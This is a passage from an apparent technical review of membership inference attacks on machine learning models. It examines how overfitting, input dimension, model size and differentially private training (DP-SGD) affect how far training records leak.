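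The gap is also a poor way to compare models of different types. On the shopping records, one of Amazon's models had a gap of 50 points, and the attack on it had a median precision of 84%. Google's model had a smaller gap, 34 points, but the attack on it was more precise.

### A square-root law

*Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the effect of scarce data. It covers fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a network trained on a large public image collection and adapts it to private images. In the simplest version, the developer trains only a new last layer. The rest of the network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer sorts those lists into classes.

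Their theory replaces the last layer with something simpler. Each class has a mean list of features, and its records scatter around the mean in a bell curve. The classifier averages the S training examples of each class, and scores a record by its inner product with that average. The attacker sees only the score. As with a published average, a record's pull on its class average shrinks relative to the random variation, in proportion to 1/√S. For large S the result is

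$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{S}}\cdot\frac{|\langle x,\,x-m\rangle|}{\sqrt{x^{\top}\Sigma x}}\cdot\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})\big)$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, x is the record's features, m is the class mean, Σ is the covariance within the class and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Four times as many examples per class halve the left-hand side, and a hundred times as many cut it to a tenth.

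The formula doesn't include the input size or the number of classes, but its middle fraction depends on a dimension. If the records scatter widely compared with the size of the class mean, that fraction is about the square root of the features' effective dimension for a typical record. The attacker's signal is then roughly √(effective dimension/S). This has the same form as the √(d/n) for published averages, with features instead of pixels and one class instead of the whole dataset. In this setting, scarce data and high dimension both raise the signal through the same ratio. Larger images would raise the leakage only if they made the features vary in more directions, and the network fixes the number of features.

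The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Tobaben and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a large image network on several datasets and attacked the resulting models with Carlini and colleagues' method, using 256 shadow models. They fitted a formula that predicts leakage from S and the number of classes. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it explained 93% of the variation in leakage. At the higher false positive rates they tested, the exponent on S was close to the theoretical −0.5. The fitted formula also explained 79% of the variation in leakage from a different pre-trained network. More classes meant somewhat more leakage, which the theory doesn't predict.

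These results assume an attacker who knows the population but none of the other training records, and the law might not hold against a better-informed attacker. The formula also underestimated the leakage that Carlini and colleagues had measured in networks trained from scratch. Tobaben and colleagues point out that every weight of such a network comes from the private data, and that Carlini and colleagues strengthened their attack with altered copies of each image. They add that the law may not hold at all for large networks trained from scratch. The experiments also don't test the effect of input size, because every dataset passed through the same network, which produced the same number of features each time.

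Farokhi and Kaafar (2020), in *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning*, prove a more general result but do not give a rate. If the model stays the same while the training set grows without limit, the information its parameters carry about any one record's membership falls to zero. They intend this to cover deep networks, but the proof assumes the training objective has a single best solution. Deep networks normally have many, because swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs.

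### Whether larger models leak more

If overfitting exposes records, an overparameterised model, one with more parameters than training records, ought to be vulnerable. Most modern image networks are overparameterised. Two papers from a group at Rice University seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether such models are more vulnerable.

Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, study linear regression on independent, normally distributed inputs. Each answer depends slightly on all d inputs, plus noise. The model uses p of the inputs, with p larger than n, and chooses the smallest weights that reproduce every training answer exactly. An attacker who knew a record's true answer could easily identify members, since only they have zero error. The paper therefore considers an attacker who sees a record's inputs and the model's prediction, but not the answer.

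The model predicts each member's own answer exactly, so members' predictions vary as much as the answers do, however large p is. Its prediction for a new record is a sum of contributions from training records that are nearly orthogonal to the new one, so that prediction shrinks towards zero as p grows. The attacker guesses "member" when the prediction is far from zero. If the model uses only a small share of the d inputs, the variance of members' predictions is p/n − 1 times that of non-members' predictions. At p/n = 2 the two variances are equal and the attacker learns nothing. The attacker's advantage is 17% at p/n = 3, 48% at 10 and 80% at 100.

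Ridge regularisation, the standard weight penalty, makes this worse when p is much larger than n, because it shrinks predictions for non-members by a larger factor than those for members. As the penalty grows, the variance ratio rises from p/n − 1 towards p/n + 1. In that limit, the advantage rises from 48% to 52% at p/n = 10, but barely changes at p/n = 100. Farokhi and Kaafar, however, prove that regularisation reduces leakage in convex models, which include linear regression. Both results can hold because Farokhi and Kaafar consider everything that the parameters reveal when a computer stores them with finite precision, and predictions can reveal more to one particular attacker while that total falls.

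The model that Tan and colleagues analyse in 2022 also predicts very poorly. In one of their examples, with 100 training records and a model that uses all 3,000 inputs, their formula gives an average squared error of 2.00 on new records. The variance of the answers is also 2, so the model does no better than always predicting zero, even though it fits its training data perfectly. This is severe overfitting, so the example doesn't show that large models leak when they generalise well.

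In *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2023) trained networks of different widths to classify shopping records, classify CIFAR-10 images and translate sentences. When they stopped training at the point of best accuracy on held-out data, wider networks were more accurate but also leaked more. When they instead stopped each network once the attacker's advantage reached a chosen value, wider networks reached that value after fewer passes through the data and were more accurate at that point. When they stopped each network at a chosen level of accuracy, the wider ones leaked less. They argue that wide networks pick up general patterns faster than they fit individual records, so a developer who stops early gets most of the benefit.

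Leakage can keep rising after accuracy on new records stops improving, because more training still lowers the loss on training records faster than the loss on new records.

The 2023 paper also has a theoretical version, for logistic regression with a ridge penalty. A few informative features determine the class, and a long tail of weak, irrelevant features makes the model larger. With a well-chosen penalty, a longer tail improves both accuracy and privacy. But the paper proves that at any fixed penalty setting, the attacker's advantage approaches 100% as p/n grows. Tan and colleagues divide the penalty by the number of parameters, so a fixed setting restrains a larger model less, and the developer has to strengthen the penalty as the model grows.

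The papers also differ in their data. In the linear regression, all the inputs vary equally, so each added parameter adds a full effective dimension. In the logistic model, the added features are so weak that the effective dimension never exceeds four times the number of informative features. Under a very strong penalty, logistic regression becomes an averaging classifier much like the one that Tobaben and colleagues analyse, and the attacker's signal is again about √(effective dimension/n). With five training records per informative feature, as in one of the paper's examples, this limits the advantage to about 35%, however many parameters the model has. The linear regression has no such limit, because its variance ratio of p/n + 1 keeps growing as parameters are added.

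### Records that stay exposed in accurate models

The 2023 paper includes a formula for how much training on one record changes the model's output for that record. Let z₀ be the output that a model trained without the record would give it, before conversion to a probability, and let z be the output after training with it. Then, for large n and p,

$$z=z_0+\gamma\,\big(y-q(z)\big)$$

where y is the record's label (0 or 1), q(z) is the probability that the model gives to label 1, and γ measures how far the model bends to fit a single record. If the model would have classified the record correctly and confidently anyway, y − q(z) is close to zero and training on it changes little. If the model would have been confidently wrong, the output can move by almost γ.

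The main reply to the overfitting explanation is that the generalisation gap is an average, which can hide a few badly exposed records. Suppose a network has 50,000 training images and would classify 49,950 of them equally well without having trained on them. The other 50 are odd or mislabelled, and the network matches their labels only because it trained on them. The gap is then 0.1 percentage points, but an attacker who checks the network's answers on those 50 images can identify every one as a member of the training set. Defenders of the overfitting explanation can fairly say that the network did overfit to those 50 images, but then a small average gap isn't evidence that everyone in the data is safe.

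Khalil and colleagues examined the training images that an attacker could identify at a false positive rate of 1% in their most accurate CIFAR-10 network, which used a mild penalty and 25% dropout. Most of these images lay at the edges of their classes in the network's features, such as a cat behind a red net and a tiny bird in a large blue sky. For such images, the network tended to rely on irrelevant details like the net. This agrees with the earlier finding that distance from the rest of the data raises leakage. However, the network classified 99.9% of its training images correctly and 91.8% of new ones, a gap of 8 points. The experiment therefore shows that an accurate model can leak, but it doesn't show that a model without such a gap does.

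Yeom and colleagues prove that a model can leak training records without a generalization gap, but their proof relies on a dishonest supplier of training software. The supplier's software adds a few extra examples for each training record, with inputs and labels that a secret key generates from the record. The finished model behaves almost normally on ordinary data. Anyone with the key can generate the extra inputs for a record and check whether the model returns the secret labels. With ten classes and three extra examples per record, a record outside the training set would pass about once in a thousand times. Yeom and colleagues report that the attack works on convolutional networks with little loss of accuracy. Because it requires tampering, the attack is little evidence of how honest training behaves.

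The measurements by Tobaben and colleagues are more informative about honest training. They fine-tuned 257 models on a two-class set of tissue images and measured the leakage of each image separately. At several fixed ranks in order of exposure, leakage fell with the number of examples per class (S) at close to the predicted rate, with exponents between −0.48 and −0.57. For the most exposed image, the exponent was only −0.27, so halving the leakage takes about 13 times as many examples per class instead of four.

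They then calculated how many examples per class would bring the attacker's true positive rate down to the maximum that differential privacy allows at ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 10%. The answer is 160 examples per class for the average image and 7 million for the most exposed one. For ε = 0.25, the numbers are 5,400 and 5.5 billion. The larger figures come from extending the fitted line far beyond the data. They may also be too pessimistic, because the highest of thousands of noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate, and this error doesn't shrink as S grows. Even so, collecting more data protects the typical record much sooner than the most unusual one.

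## What happens when only the size of the input changes

Longer records might be easier to identify because they give an attacker more clues, or because they make the model overfit. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to change the number of inputs d and hold everything else fixed. In the experiments that come closest, something else also changes, usually the amount of overfitting or the parameter count p.

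### A synthetic test with 1 to 10,000 features

The most direct test is in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019). They generated artificial records, with the centre of each class at a corner of a d-dimensional cube and the class's records scattered around it in a bell curve. They tried 18 values of d between 1 and 10,000, with either 2 or 100 classes. Each time they drew 20,000 records, trained a network on half of them and kept the other half for testing. The network always had two hidden layers of 50 neurons and trained for 100 passes through the data.

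They measured leakage through the input gradient, which describes how much the network's answer would change if each input number changed slightly. Training tends to push the boundary between classes away from the training records, so small input changes should affect the answers on those records less. For each record, they added up the absolute values of the gradient over all inputs, then computed how strongly the total correlated with membership in the training set.

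The correlation was almost zero with up to about 100 features. It was clear between about 1,000 and 10,000 features, but faded towards the top of that range.

The network's accuracy also changed with the number of features. With two classes and few features, the network was almost 100% accurate on both training and new records. At around 100 features, its accuracy on new records began to fall, so a generalisation gap opened. At around 1,000 features, its accuracy on training records also began to fall, and the gap narrowed. With 100 classes, accuracy on new records was low throughout, and accuracy on training records was high only between 1,000 and 10,000 features.

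The researchers changed only the input dimension d, which suggests that the longer records caused the overfitting. But the signal can also be attributed to the overfitting itself, because it appeared when the network overfitted and faded when the network stopped fitting its data, although the records were still getting longer. If clues simply added up, as they do in a published average, the signal should have kept growing.

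I think the second reading fits the upper end of the range better, but both are hard to apply to images because the network's parameter count grows with the number of features in a way that a convolutional network's would not. Every neuron in the first layer has a weight for every input, as in the 20-point experiment of Smorodinsky and colleagues. With two classes, the network therefore grows from about 2,800 parameters at d = 1 to about 503,000 at d = 10,000. It passes 10,000 parameters, one for each training record, at about 146 features, close to where the overfitting began.

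Shokri, Strobel and Zick also repeated the test with a smaller network (one layer of 5 neurons) and a larger one (three layers of 100). The signal rose and fell in the same way, but its strength and the range of d where it appeared depended on the network. So 1,000 features is not a general threshold above which records become exposed.

### Real datasets with few and many features

The same researchers attacked networks trained on six real datasets, using each network's loss, confidence and input gradients as evidence.

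| Dataset | Features | Classes | Training records | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 24 | 2 | 2,500 | 85% | 85% |
| Diabetic patients | 127 | 2 | 5,000 | 64% | 61% |
| Shopping records | 600 | 100 | 10,000 | 100% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 15,000 | 93% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 30,000 | 97% | 29% |
| Texas hospital records | 6,170 | 100 | 10,000 | 98% | 52% |

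(The paper lists 24 features for the census records but also describes converting them into 104 columns. Either number is small.)

No attack did better than guessing on the census records or the diabetic patients, while all three kinds of evidence worked on the shopping and Texas records. These results don't isolate the effect of dimension, because the datasets also differ in the gap between training and test accuracy. The gap was 0 and 3 points for the first two datasets, and 25 and 46 for the other two. Shokri, Strobel and Zick suggest that the attacks failed because those networks did not overfit. The number of classes also differs, and the earlier evidence on classes would predict the same ordering.

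The Texas records allow a better comparison, because two groups of researchers trained models on 10,000 of them with the same 6,170 features and 100 classes. The model that Google's service trained was right on 67% of its training records and 52% of new ones. The network in the table was also right on 52% of new records, but on 98% of its training records. An attacker who only checks whether the model's answer is right would have an advantage of 15% against the first model and 46% against the second. Since the records had the same number of features, the difference comes from how closely each model fitted its training records.

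The image datasets show a weakness in the synthetic test. Attacks that used input gradients failed on both datasets, even though gaps of 40 and 68 points guarantee that a much simpler attack would succeed. Shokri, Strobel and Zick explain that the gradients vary so much between images that the difference between members and non-members is hidden. The failure of a gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that records are safe. The conclusion still holds for the synthetic records with few features, because attacks based on the loss failed there too.

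### Tests that stay at the low end

Tonni, Vatsalan and colleagues (2020), in *Data and Model Dependencies of Membership Inference Attacks*, trained small two-class networks on increasing numbers of randomly chosen features from shopping, Texas hospital and census records. The number of features had no effect on the accuracy of the attack.

But their datasets had only 14 to 16 features, far fewer than the number at which any signal appeared in the synthetic test. With 16 features and 10,000 records, the formula for published averages also gives a best possible advantage of under 2%. The networks did not overfit either, since their accuracy on training records and on new records differed by about a percentage point. Both explanations predict a flat line in these conditions, so the result does not help to choose between them.

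Tonni and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that attacks can succeed without any overfitting. Their five-layer networks were equally accurate on training records and new ones (about 90% on the census data), and the attack was right 71% of the time. However, they set up every experiment so that 75% of the records were members. If the records used to test the attack had the same mix, always answering "member" would have been right 75% of the time, and the 71% would not be evidence of leakage.

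*A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation* (2025) found that an attack on artificial patient files improved as the number of features grew, until it could reliably separate members of the training data from non-members. Results are reported as AUC, the probability that an attacker's score ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.45 for files with 5 features and 0.44 for files with 10, and the advantage was below 0.4% in both cases. The study attributes the later improvement to the artificial files becoming less realistic as they got longer, so the attack might have been detecting unrealistic files rather than a model's memorisation of someone's file.

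### Larger images can be harder to memorise

Convolutional networks allow d to change while p stays fixed. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses this property. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. If the model has memorised its training data, it generates copies of training images instead.

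The researchers counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. For each image size, they looked for the largest training set at which about 90% of generated images were still copies. They made the smaller images by shrinking the originals, and used the same network and number of passes through the data for every size.

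| Image size | Input dimension d | Largest memorised set, CIFAR-10 | Largest memorised set, faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 192 | about 8,000 | not tested |
| 16×16 | 768 | just over 4,000 | 8,000 to 10,000 |
| 32×32 | 3,072 | about 1,000 | close to 4,000 |
| 64×64 | 12,288 | not tested | 500 to 1,000 |

On both datasets, larger images meant less memorisation, probably because the network has a fixed capacity and each larger image takes up more of it. Gu and colleagues also kept CIFAR-10 images at 32×32 and made the network wider, and the largest memorised set grew about fourfold, to around 5,000 images. So in these models, raising d reduced memorisation and raising p increased it. In the synthetic test d and p rose together, so the rise in p could have hidden any such effect of d.

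Copying is a much stricter test than membership. A model that never reproduces a training image may still respond to it differently from an image it has not seen. At 32×32, Gu and colleagues' models trained on 5,000 images copied only 9% of the time, even after 40,000 passes through the data. In *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a similar model on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images for only 400 passes, and their attack was right 99% of the time about whether an image was in the training set. The attacker has the model's parameters, computes the correction an image would cause in each layer, and uses shadow models to learn what these corrections look like for members.

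Pang and colleagues also tested this attack on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, at sizes between 64×64 and 256×256. The attack's accuracy peaked at 128×128 and dropped noticeably at 256×256. They suggest that larger images contain more detail that separates training images from others, but also take longer to learn, so a model trained for a fixed time overfits the largest images less.

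Two of their other results support the training-time explanation. The attack became more accurate when they trained for longer, and its accuracy fell by nearly 10% when they increased the number of noise-removal steps to 2,000, which also slows learning. The rise between 64×64 and 128×128 is weaker evidence that detail helps the attacker. Under the paper's default settings, the attack was already right about 99% of the time at 64×64, so unless this test used shorter training, there was almost no room for improvement. They also didn't train the models for each size until they all fitted their data equally well, which would show whether the drop at 256×256 is due only to too little training.

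One negative result comes from documents that people want to protect. In *An Empirical Study of Black-Box Based Membership Inference Attacks*, Kwon, Woo and Koo (2025) ran nine existing attacks on models trained on images of identity cards and driving licences, and concluded that too many features may make the attacks less accurate. This contradicts a simple rule that longer records are more exposed, but not the theory of averages, which assumes an attacker who makes the best possible use of every number. Real attacks may use the extra detail poorly. Identity cards could also be a special case, since cards of the same type share a layout and most of their pixels hardly differ between people.

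### Different pictures at the same size

If input size were the main cause of leakage, datasets with images of the same size should leak about equally. Lange, Heykeroth and Rahm (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Image Dataset Features on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, scaled the images in four datasets to 32×32 pixels with three colour channels, so d was always 3,072. They trained the same small convolutional network on each dataset and attacked it with a version of Carlini and colleagues' method that needs less computation. Each dataset had ten classes and between 50,000 and 73,000 training images.

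| Dataset | Score on new images (F1, similar to accuracy) | AUC of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

With d, p and the number of classes all fixed, the leakage ranged from almost none to severe. It was worst where the network was least accurate on new images. A network that is right on 99% of new digits can have a gap between training and test accuracy of at most about one point, while a network that is right on 78% of new CIFAR-10 images can have a gap of up to 22 points.

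Lange and colleagues relate the leakage to entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are, which rises in the same order. Entropy seems unlikely to be the underlying cause, because Tonni and colleagues found that higher entropy went with less accurate attacks in their tables of customer and patient records. Difficulty explains the image results at least as well.

The greyscale versions are a useful test of effective dimension because they keep d at 3,072 but have only 1,024 independent values per image. Lange and colleagues made them by converting the house numbers and CIFAR-10 to grey and copying the grey values into all three channels. Having a third as many independent values would cut the leakage score of an exact published average to a third, but the classifiers' AUC barely changed. It stayed at 0.71 for the house numbers and went from 0.86 to 0.87 for CIFAR-10. The classifiers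 were also nearly as accurate on grey images as on colour ones, so the colour values had probably contributed little to learning or memorising.

Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026) argue in *Res-MIA* that the membership signal lies in fine detail. They attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10 by ten cooperating parties, each with 5,000 images. The attacker blurs an image in five steps, by reducing its resolution and enlarging it again, and records how quickly the network's confidence drops. Confidence dropped faster on training images. The attack reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for the simple loss attack, and needed no shadow models.

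The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, which, if correct, would give large images a specific way to leak, because they have more fine detail to memorise. The score is the average drop per step, so the steps in between cancel out and only the first and last images count. The paper describes the last image as reduced to a single pixel, which leaves one flat colour. A large drop then shows that the network relied on something other than average colour, which could be the shape of a horse as easily as the texture of its coat. The paper also reports that a smoother way of enlarging the images cuts the AUC to 0.72. A single colour looks the same however it is enlarged, so the attack may not have worked quite as described. Every image the network trained on was 32×32, so the study contains no comparison between input sizes.

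### Changing how much the attacker sees

The cleanest way to test whether clues add up in neural networks is to keep the training fixed and change only what the attacker observes. Shafran, Peleg and Hoshen studied models that produce images in *Membership Inference Attacks are Easier on Difficult Problems* (2021). Some of these models translate one kind of picture into another, such as a street map into a satellite photograph, and others label every pixel with the type of object it belongs to. The attacker knows the correct output, compares the model's output with it, and guesses that the example was in the training data if the error is small.

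In one experiment, an attacker saw between 1 and 200 randomly chosen pixels of a model's output, with results averaged over ten repetitions. The attack improved as the number of pixels grew. The model was the same each time, so its overfitting, parameters and training data were all fixed. Each pixel gives weak evidence of whether a record was in the training data, and many pixels together give strong evidence, as the coordinates of a published average do.

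However, the number of outputs changed here, not the length of the training records. A classifier with ten classes returns ten numbers whether the photograph is small or large. The result therefore matters most for models that generate images or label them pixel by pixel, because a larger picture gives an attacker more outputs to examine.

Shafran and colleagues also found a case where having many outputs did not help the attacker. They attacked an auto-encoder, a model that learns to return the picture it receives, which had been trained on photographs of faces. The AUC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. It was over 0.99 against another model, which had to draw a face from the same collection given only the positions of features such as the eyes and mouth. Their explanation is that an auto-encoder does not need to memorise because its input already contains the whole answer, while the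 second model has to supply details that its input lacks and can do so from memory for its training images. The two models also have different designs, but the explanation fits the arithmetic of averages, because adding up thousands of pixels helps only if each carries some trace of the record.

### How to separate input size from overfitting

Together, the experiments suggest that a model leaks when it fits its training records more closely than new ones, and that the leak is easier to exploit when the attacker sees more numbers that carry traces of the record. Longer records matter when they increase the overfitting or the count of these numbers. They tend to increase both in a fully connected network, because they add weights, but can reduce both in a convolutional network with a fixed number of parameters and a fixed training time. None of the experiments shows whether input size has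 an effect when overfitting is equal.

A researcher could find out by matching the generalisation gap while varying d:

1. Take one set of high-resolution photographs and make copies of it at several sizes, such as 32×32, 64×64, 128×128 and 256×256, with the same people and labels in each.
2. Train the same convolutional network on each copy, averaging over positions before the last layer so that p does not change.
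3. Stop each network when its gap reaches a chosen value, such as 5 points, and repeat this for several values.
4. Attack every network with the same method, and compare both the advantage and the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

If overfitting is the only cause of leakage, leakage should be the same at every image size. Leakage should rise with image size if dimension matters in its own right, even though the gap between training and test performance does not grow.

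Tan and colleagues (2023) came closest to isolating the effect of input size when they compared leakage at equal accuracy. In their logistic regression, every added parameter is also an added input, so their finding that larger models can leak less also applies to longer records. But the added inputs are weak and irrelevant, so they represent background detail fairly well but not extra pixels that show a face more clearly. Equal accuracy on new records also does not guarantee an equal gap between accuracy on training records and on new ones.

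The choice of attack matters. With the gap fixed at 5 points, an attacker who only checks whether the answer is right gets an advantage of 5% at every image size, whether or not dimension affects exposure. Only a stronger attack, such as one that calibrates a separate test for each record, could show a difference, and that difference may be small. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) compared many attacks and found that, on every dataset except MNIST, the best had less than 1.5 times the advantage of the attacker who checks answers, which would be less than 7.5% in this example. The ratio can be higher, as in the experiments of Khalil and colleagues, where label smoothing raised it to about 2.7. Still, with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, the sampling error of an advantage is about 0.7 points, so the researcher would need to train several networks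 at each size.

An average gap can hide a few badly exposed records, so the researcher should also compare the leakage of the same photographs at each size, particularly the most exposed ones.

Two more runs would make the result easier to interpret. The first would enlarge the 32×32 images to 256×256 by copying pixels, which raises d without adding information. If leakage still rose, the cause would be how the network handles large inputs, not the extra detail. The second would train a model on each image size for the same time, without matching the gap. Matching removes any leakage that larger images cause through overfitting, and a developer choosing a resolution needs to know about that leakage too.

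## The case that noise must cost more accuracy in high dimensions

A developer whose model leaks too much can add noise to hide individual records, but the worry is that this fails in high dimensions, where developers need it most. The noise has to cover every number that a record can influence, so longer records and larger models need more noise, and at some size the noise hides whatever the model was supposed to learn. We start again with the average of n records, because a short calculation gives both the amount of noise and its effect on the attacker.

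### What it takes to hide a record in an average

The usual tool is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds an independent random draw from a bell curve to every number in an answer. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, give the standard rule for the width of the curve. For ε below 1, the answer is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of at least

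$$\frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where Δ is the sensitivity, here the longest straight-line distance that replacing one record can move the whole list of numbers.

At δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 1, the edge of the rule's range, the noise has to be 4.84 times the sensitivity. (An exact calculation gives 3.73, so the rule adds about 30% more noise than necessary. The figures here follow the rule.)

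Take the earlier average of 10,000 records whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. Replacing a record with its exact opposite moves each coordinate of the average by 2/n, or 0.0002. Over d coordinates, those small moves amount to a straight-line distance of 2√d/n, so each coordinate needs noise of 9.69√d/n. The noise in every coordinate grows with d because it has to hide the combined length of all the pulls. Dividing by the sampling error, 1/√n, gives

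$$\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{sampling error}}\approx 9.7\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

This is the same d/n that determines the leakage score of a typical record. The last column of the table shows how many records an exact average would need to match the accuracy of the noisy average of 10,000 records.

| Record | d | Noise per coordinate | Noise ÷ sampling error | Best advantage after noise | Equivalent number of records |
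|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 yes/no answers | 24 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 2% | 8,200 |
| 32×32 colour image | 3,072 | 0.054 | 5.4 | 4% | 335 |
| 224×224 colour image | 150,528 | 0.38 | 38 | 4% | 7 |

The noise cuts the best attacker's advantage from 22% for one image and 95% for the other to about 4% for both. For the larger image, though, the developer collects 10,000 photographs and publishes a result about as accurate as an average of seven.

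An advantage of 4% is far below the 46% that ε = 1 permits in theory, and the difference comes from δ. Under the Gaussian mechanism, a few extreme outputs always favour one dataset by more than the factor e^ε. The rule adds enough noise to keep the probability of such outputs below δ, and with that much noise, ordinary outputs reveal very little about any record. Even an attacker who knows the other 9,999 records and only has to decide between the last record and its exact opposite gets an advantage of about 8%.

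More data helps because the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The two are equal when n is about 94 times d, which is 2,300 records for the 24 answers, 290,000 for the small image and 14 million for the large one.

The loss of accuracy follows from the leakage formula for a noisy average, so it isn't only a result of differential privacy being a strict standard. To bring a typical record's leakage score down from d/n to a chosen value s, the noise variance must be (d/n)/s − 1 times the sampling variance. Suppose the developer only wants the 224×224 average to be as safe as the 32×32 average is without noise, with an advantage of 22%. The noise must then be about seven times the sampling error. This is much less than the earlier figure of 38 times, but it still grows with √(d/n).

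### How DP-SGD trains a network

Neural networks are harder to protect than averages, because nobody has a useful limit on how far one record can move the finished parameters. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) argues that noise chosen for the worst case would destroy the model. The paper's algorithm, DP-SGD, limits and hides each record's influence during training instead. Each step of ordinary training takes a batch of records, computes the gradients, and moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error. Training repeats this step thousands of times, and DP-SGD modifies it.

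1. The algorithm draws the batch at random, so that each record has the same small probability of taking part, such as 1%.
2. It computes every record's gradient separately. If a gradient is longer than a set length C, the algorithm shrinks it to length C. A gradient of length 5C keeps its direction but loses four fifths of its size, while one of length 0.3C stays as it is.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σC to each of the p totals, and divides by the batch size B.
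4. It moves the parameters a small distance in the direction opposite to the noisy average.
5. A procedure called a privacy accountant works out how much of the privacy budget the steps so far have used.

Clipping bounds the sensitivity of deep networks, which can't be derived mathematically, by limiting each record's contribution to the total to at most C. The drawback is that unusual records tend to have longer gradients, so they lose more of their influence than ordinary ones.

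Random sampling reduces leakage because the attacker doesn't know which records took part in a step. For published averages, Azize and Basu show that averaging a random tenth of the records cuts the leakage score to a tenth. They also point out that a DP-SGD step is a noisy average of clipped gradients, so the same calculation applies to each step, with p coordinates in place of d.

The accounting matters because a training run uses the same records again and again. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of how much more probable that output is with one dataset than with its neighbour. This loss is random and partly offsets from step to step, so adding up the worst case for each step greatly overstates the total. Abadi and colleagues' accountant instead tracks the moments of the loss, which describe its spread, and converts them to a value of ε at the end. In their example, with 10,000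 steps, a 1% sampling rate, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier method gives ε ≈ 9.34 and the accountant gives 1.26. This lowers the guaranteed limit on how much one record can change the probability of an outcome from a factor of about 11,000 to about 3.5, with no change to the training.

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe later accountants that cover other kinds of noise, and Mokhtari and colleagues note that exact accounting now exists for DP-SGD. They recommend that researchers report which accountant they used, because a tighter one can make an old training method look improved.

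### Why more parameters mean more noise

The accountant calculates privacy loss from only the sampling rate, σ, the number of steps and δ, so a larger model uses no more of the privacy budget. But DP-SGD adds separate noise to the gradient for each parameter. Zhang (2026) points out in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* that with the other settings fixed, the total squared noise grows in proportion to the parameter count p. The length of the noise added to the averaged gradient is therefore about σC√p/B.

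The signal does not grow in the same way, because the averaged gradient cannot be longer than C, however many parameters the model has. It reaches that length only if every record in the batch has a full-length gradient and all of them point the same way. With Abadi and colleagues' settings and 50,000 training records, a batch has 500 records. The noise in one step is 0.8 times as long as the longest possible signal for a model with 10,000 parameters, 8 times for one with a million and 80 times for one with 100 million.

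Training can still work under these conditions because the noise is new at every step and partly cancels, while the useful part of the gradient keeps pointing in roughly the same direction. Over T steps the noise adds up to a length of about √T times its length in one step, and the signal to at most T times its own. But the noise also has to be stronger when there are more steps. Abadi and colleagues prove that σ must be about (B/n)√(T ln(1/δ))/ε, times a constant c. Putting the two together gives

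$$\frac{\text{accumulated noise}}{\text{largest possible signal}}\approx\frac{\sigma\sqrt{p}}{B\sqrt{T}}=c\,\frac{\sqrt{p\,\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}$$

The ratio does not depend on the batch size or the number of steps, so a developer cannot lower it by training for longer or in larger batches (within the range where the rule for σ holds). Only a smaller model, a looser privacy budget or more records will lower it. For the million-parameter model the ratio is 0.08, but this compares the noise with the largest possible signal. The records' gradients never agree perfectly, so the real signal is much shorter and the noise is larger relative to it.

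The averaged gradient can be much smaller than the noise added to it. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) compares their sizes in single training steps. With 4,096 images per batch, the gradient was 1.75 times the size of the noise on CIFAR-10 but only 0.20 times on CIFAR-100, a harder task with images of the same size. Halving the batch cut these ratios to 0.68 and 0.12. In one image network at ε = 4, adding noise raised the gradient's effective dimension, which the paper calls effective rank, from about 11 to about 197. This happened because the noise was added in every direction, including the many where the gradient was almost zero.

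*Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) proves that DP-SGD for linear regression cannot avoid an error term that grows with the number of parameters. It also proposes a different algorithm that does much better in some high-dimensional settings, so the proof shows a limit of DP-SGD only. A stronger argument has to cover every private algorithm.

### Why accurate answers expose their contributors

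In *A Primer on Private Statistics* (2020), Kamath and Ullman add up the squared errors over all d coordinates of a private average. With the Gaussian mechanism, the total is d/n from sampling plus a privacy term of order d²/(ε²n²), ignoring logarithms. They prove that every differentially private algorithm has, on at least one population, a total error not much below the smaller of that privacy term and the error from always answering zero.

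The proof shows how an attacker can exploit an accurate answer. The attacker scores a record by how strongly the published answer points in the same direction as the record, as in the attack on exact averages, but without dividing by the variance. Let E be the expected total squared error of the answer.

1. If the record was not in the data, its score averages zero, because the answer has nothing to do with it. The score typically strays from zero by at most 2√E, so a more accurate answer also makes outsiders' scores more predictable.
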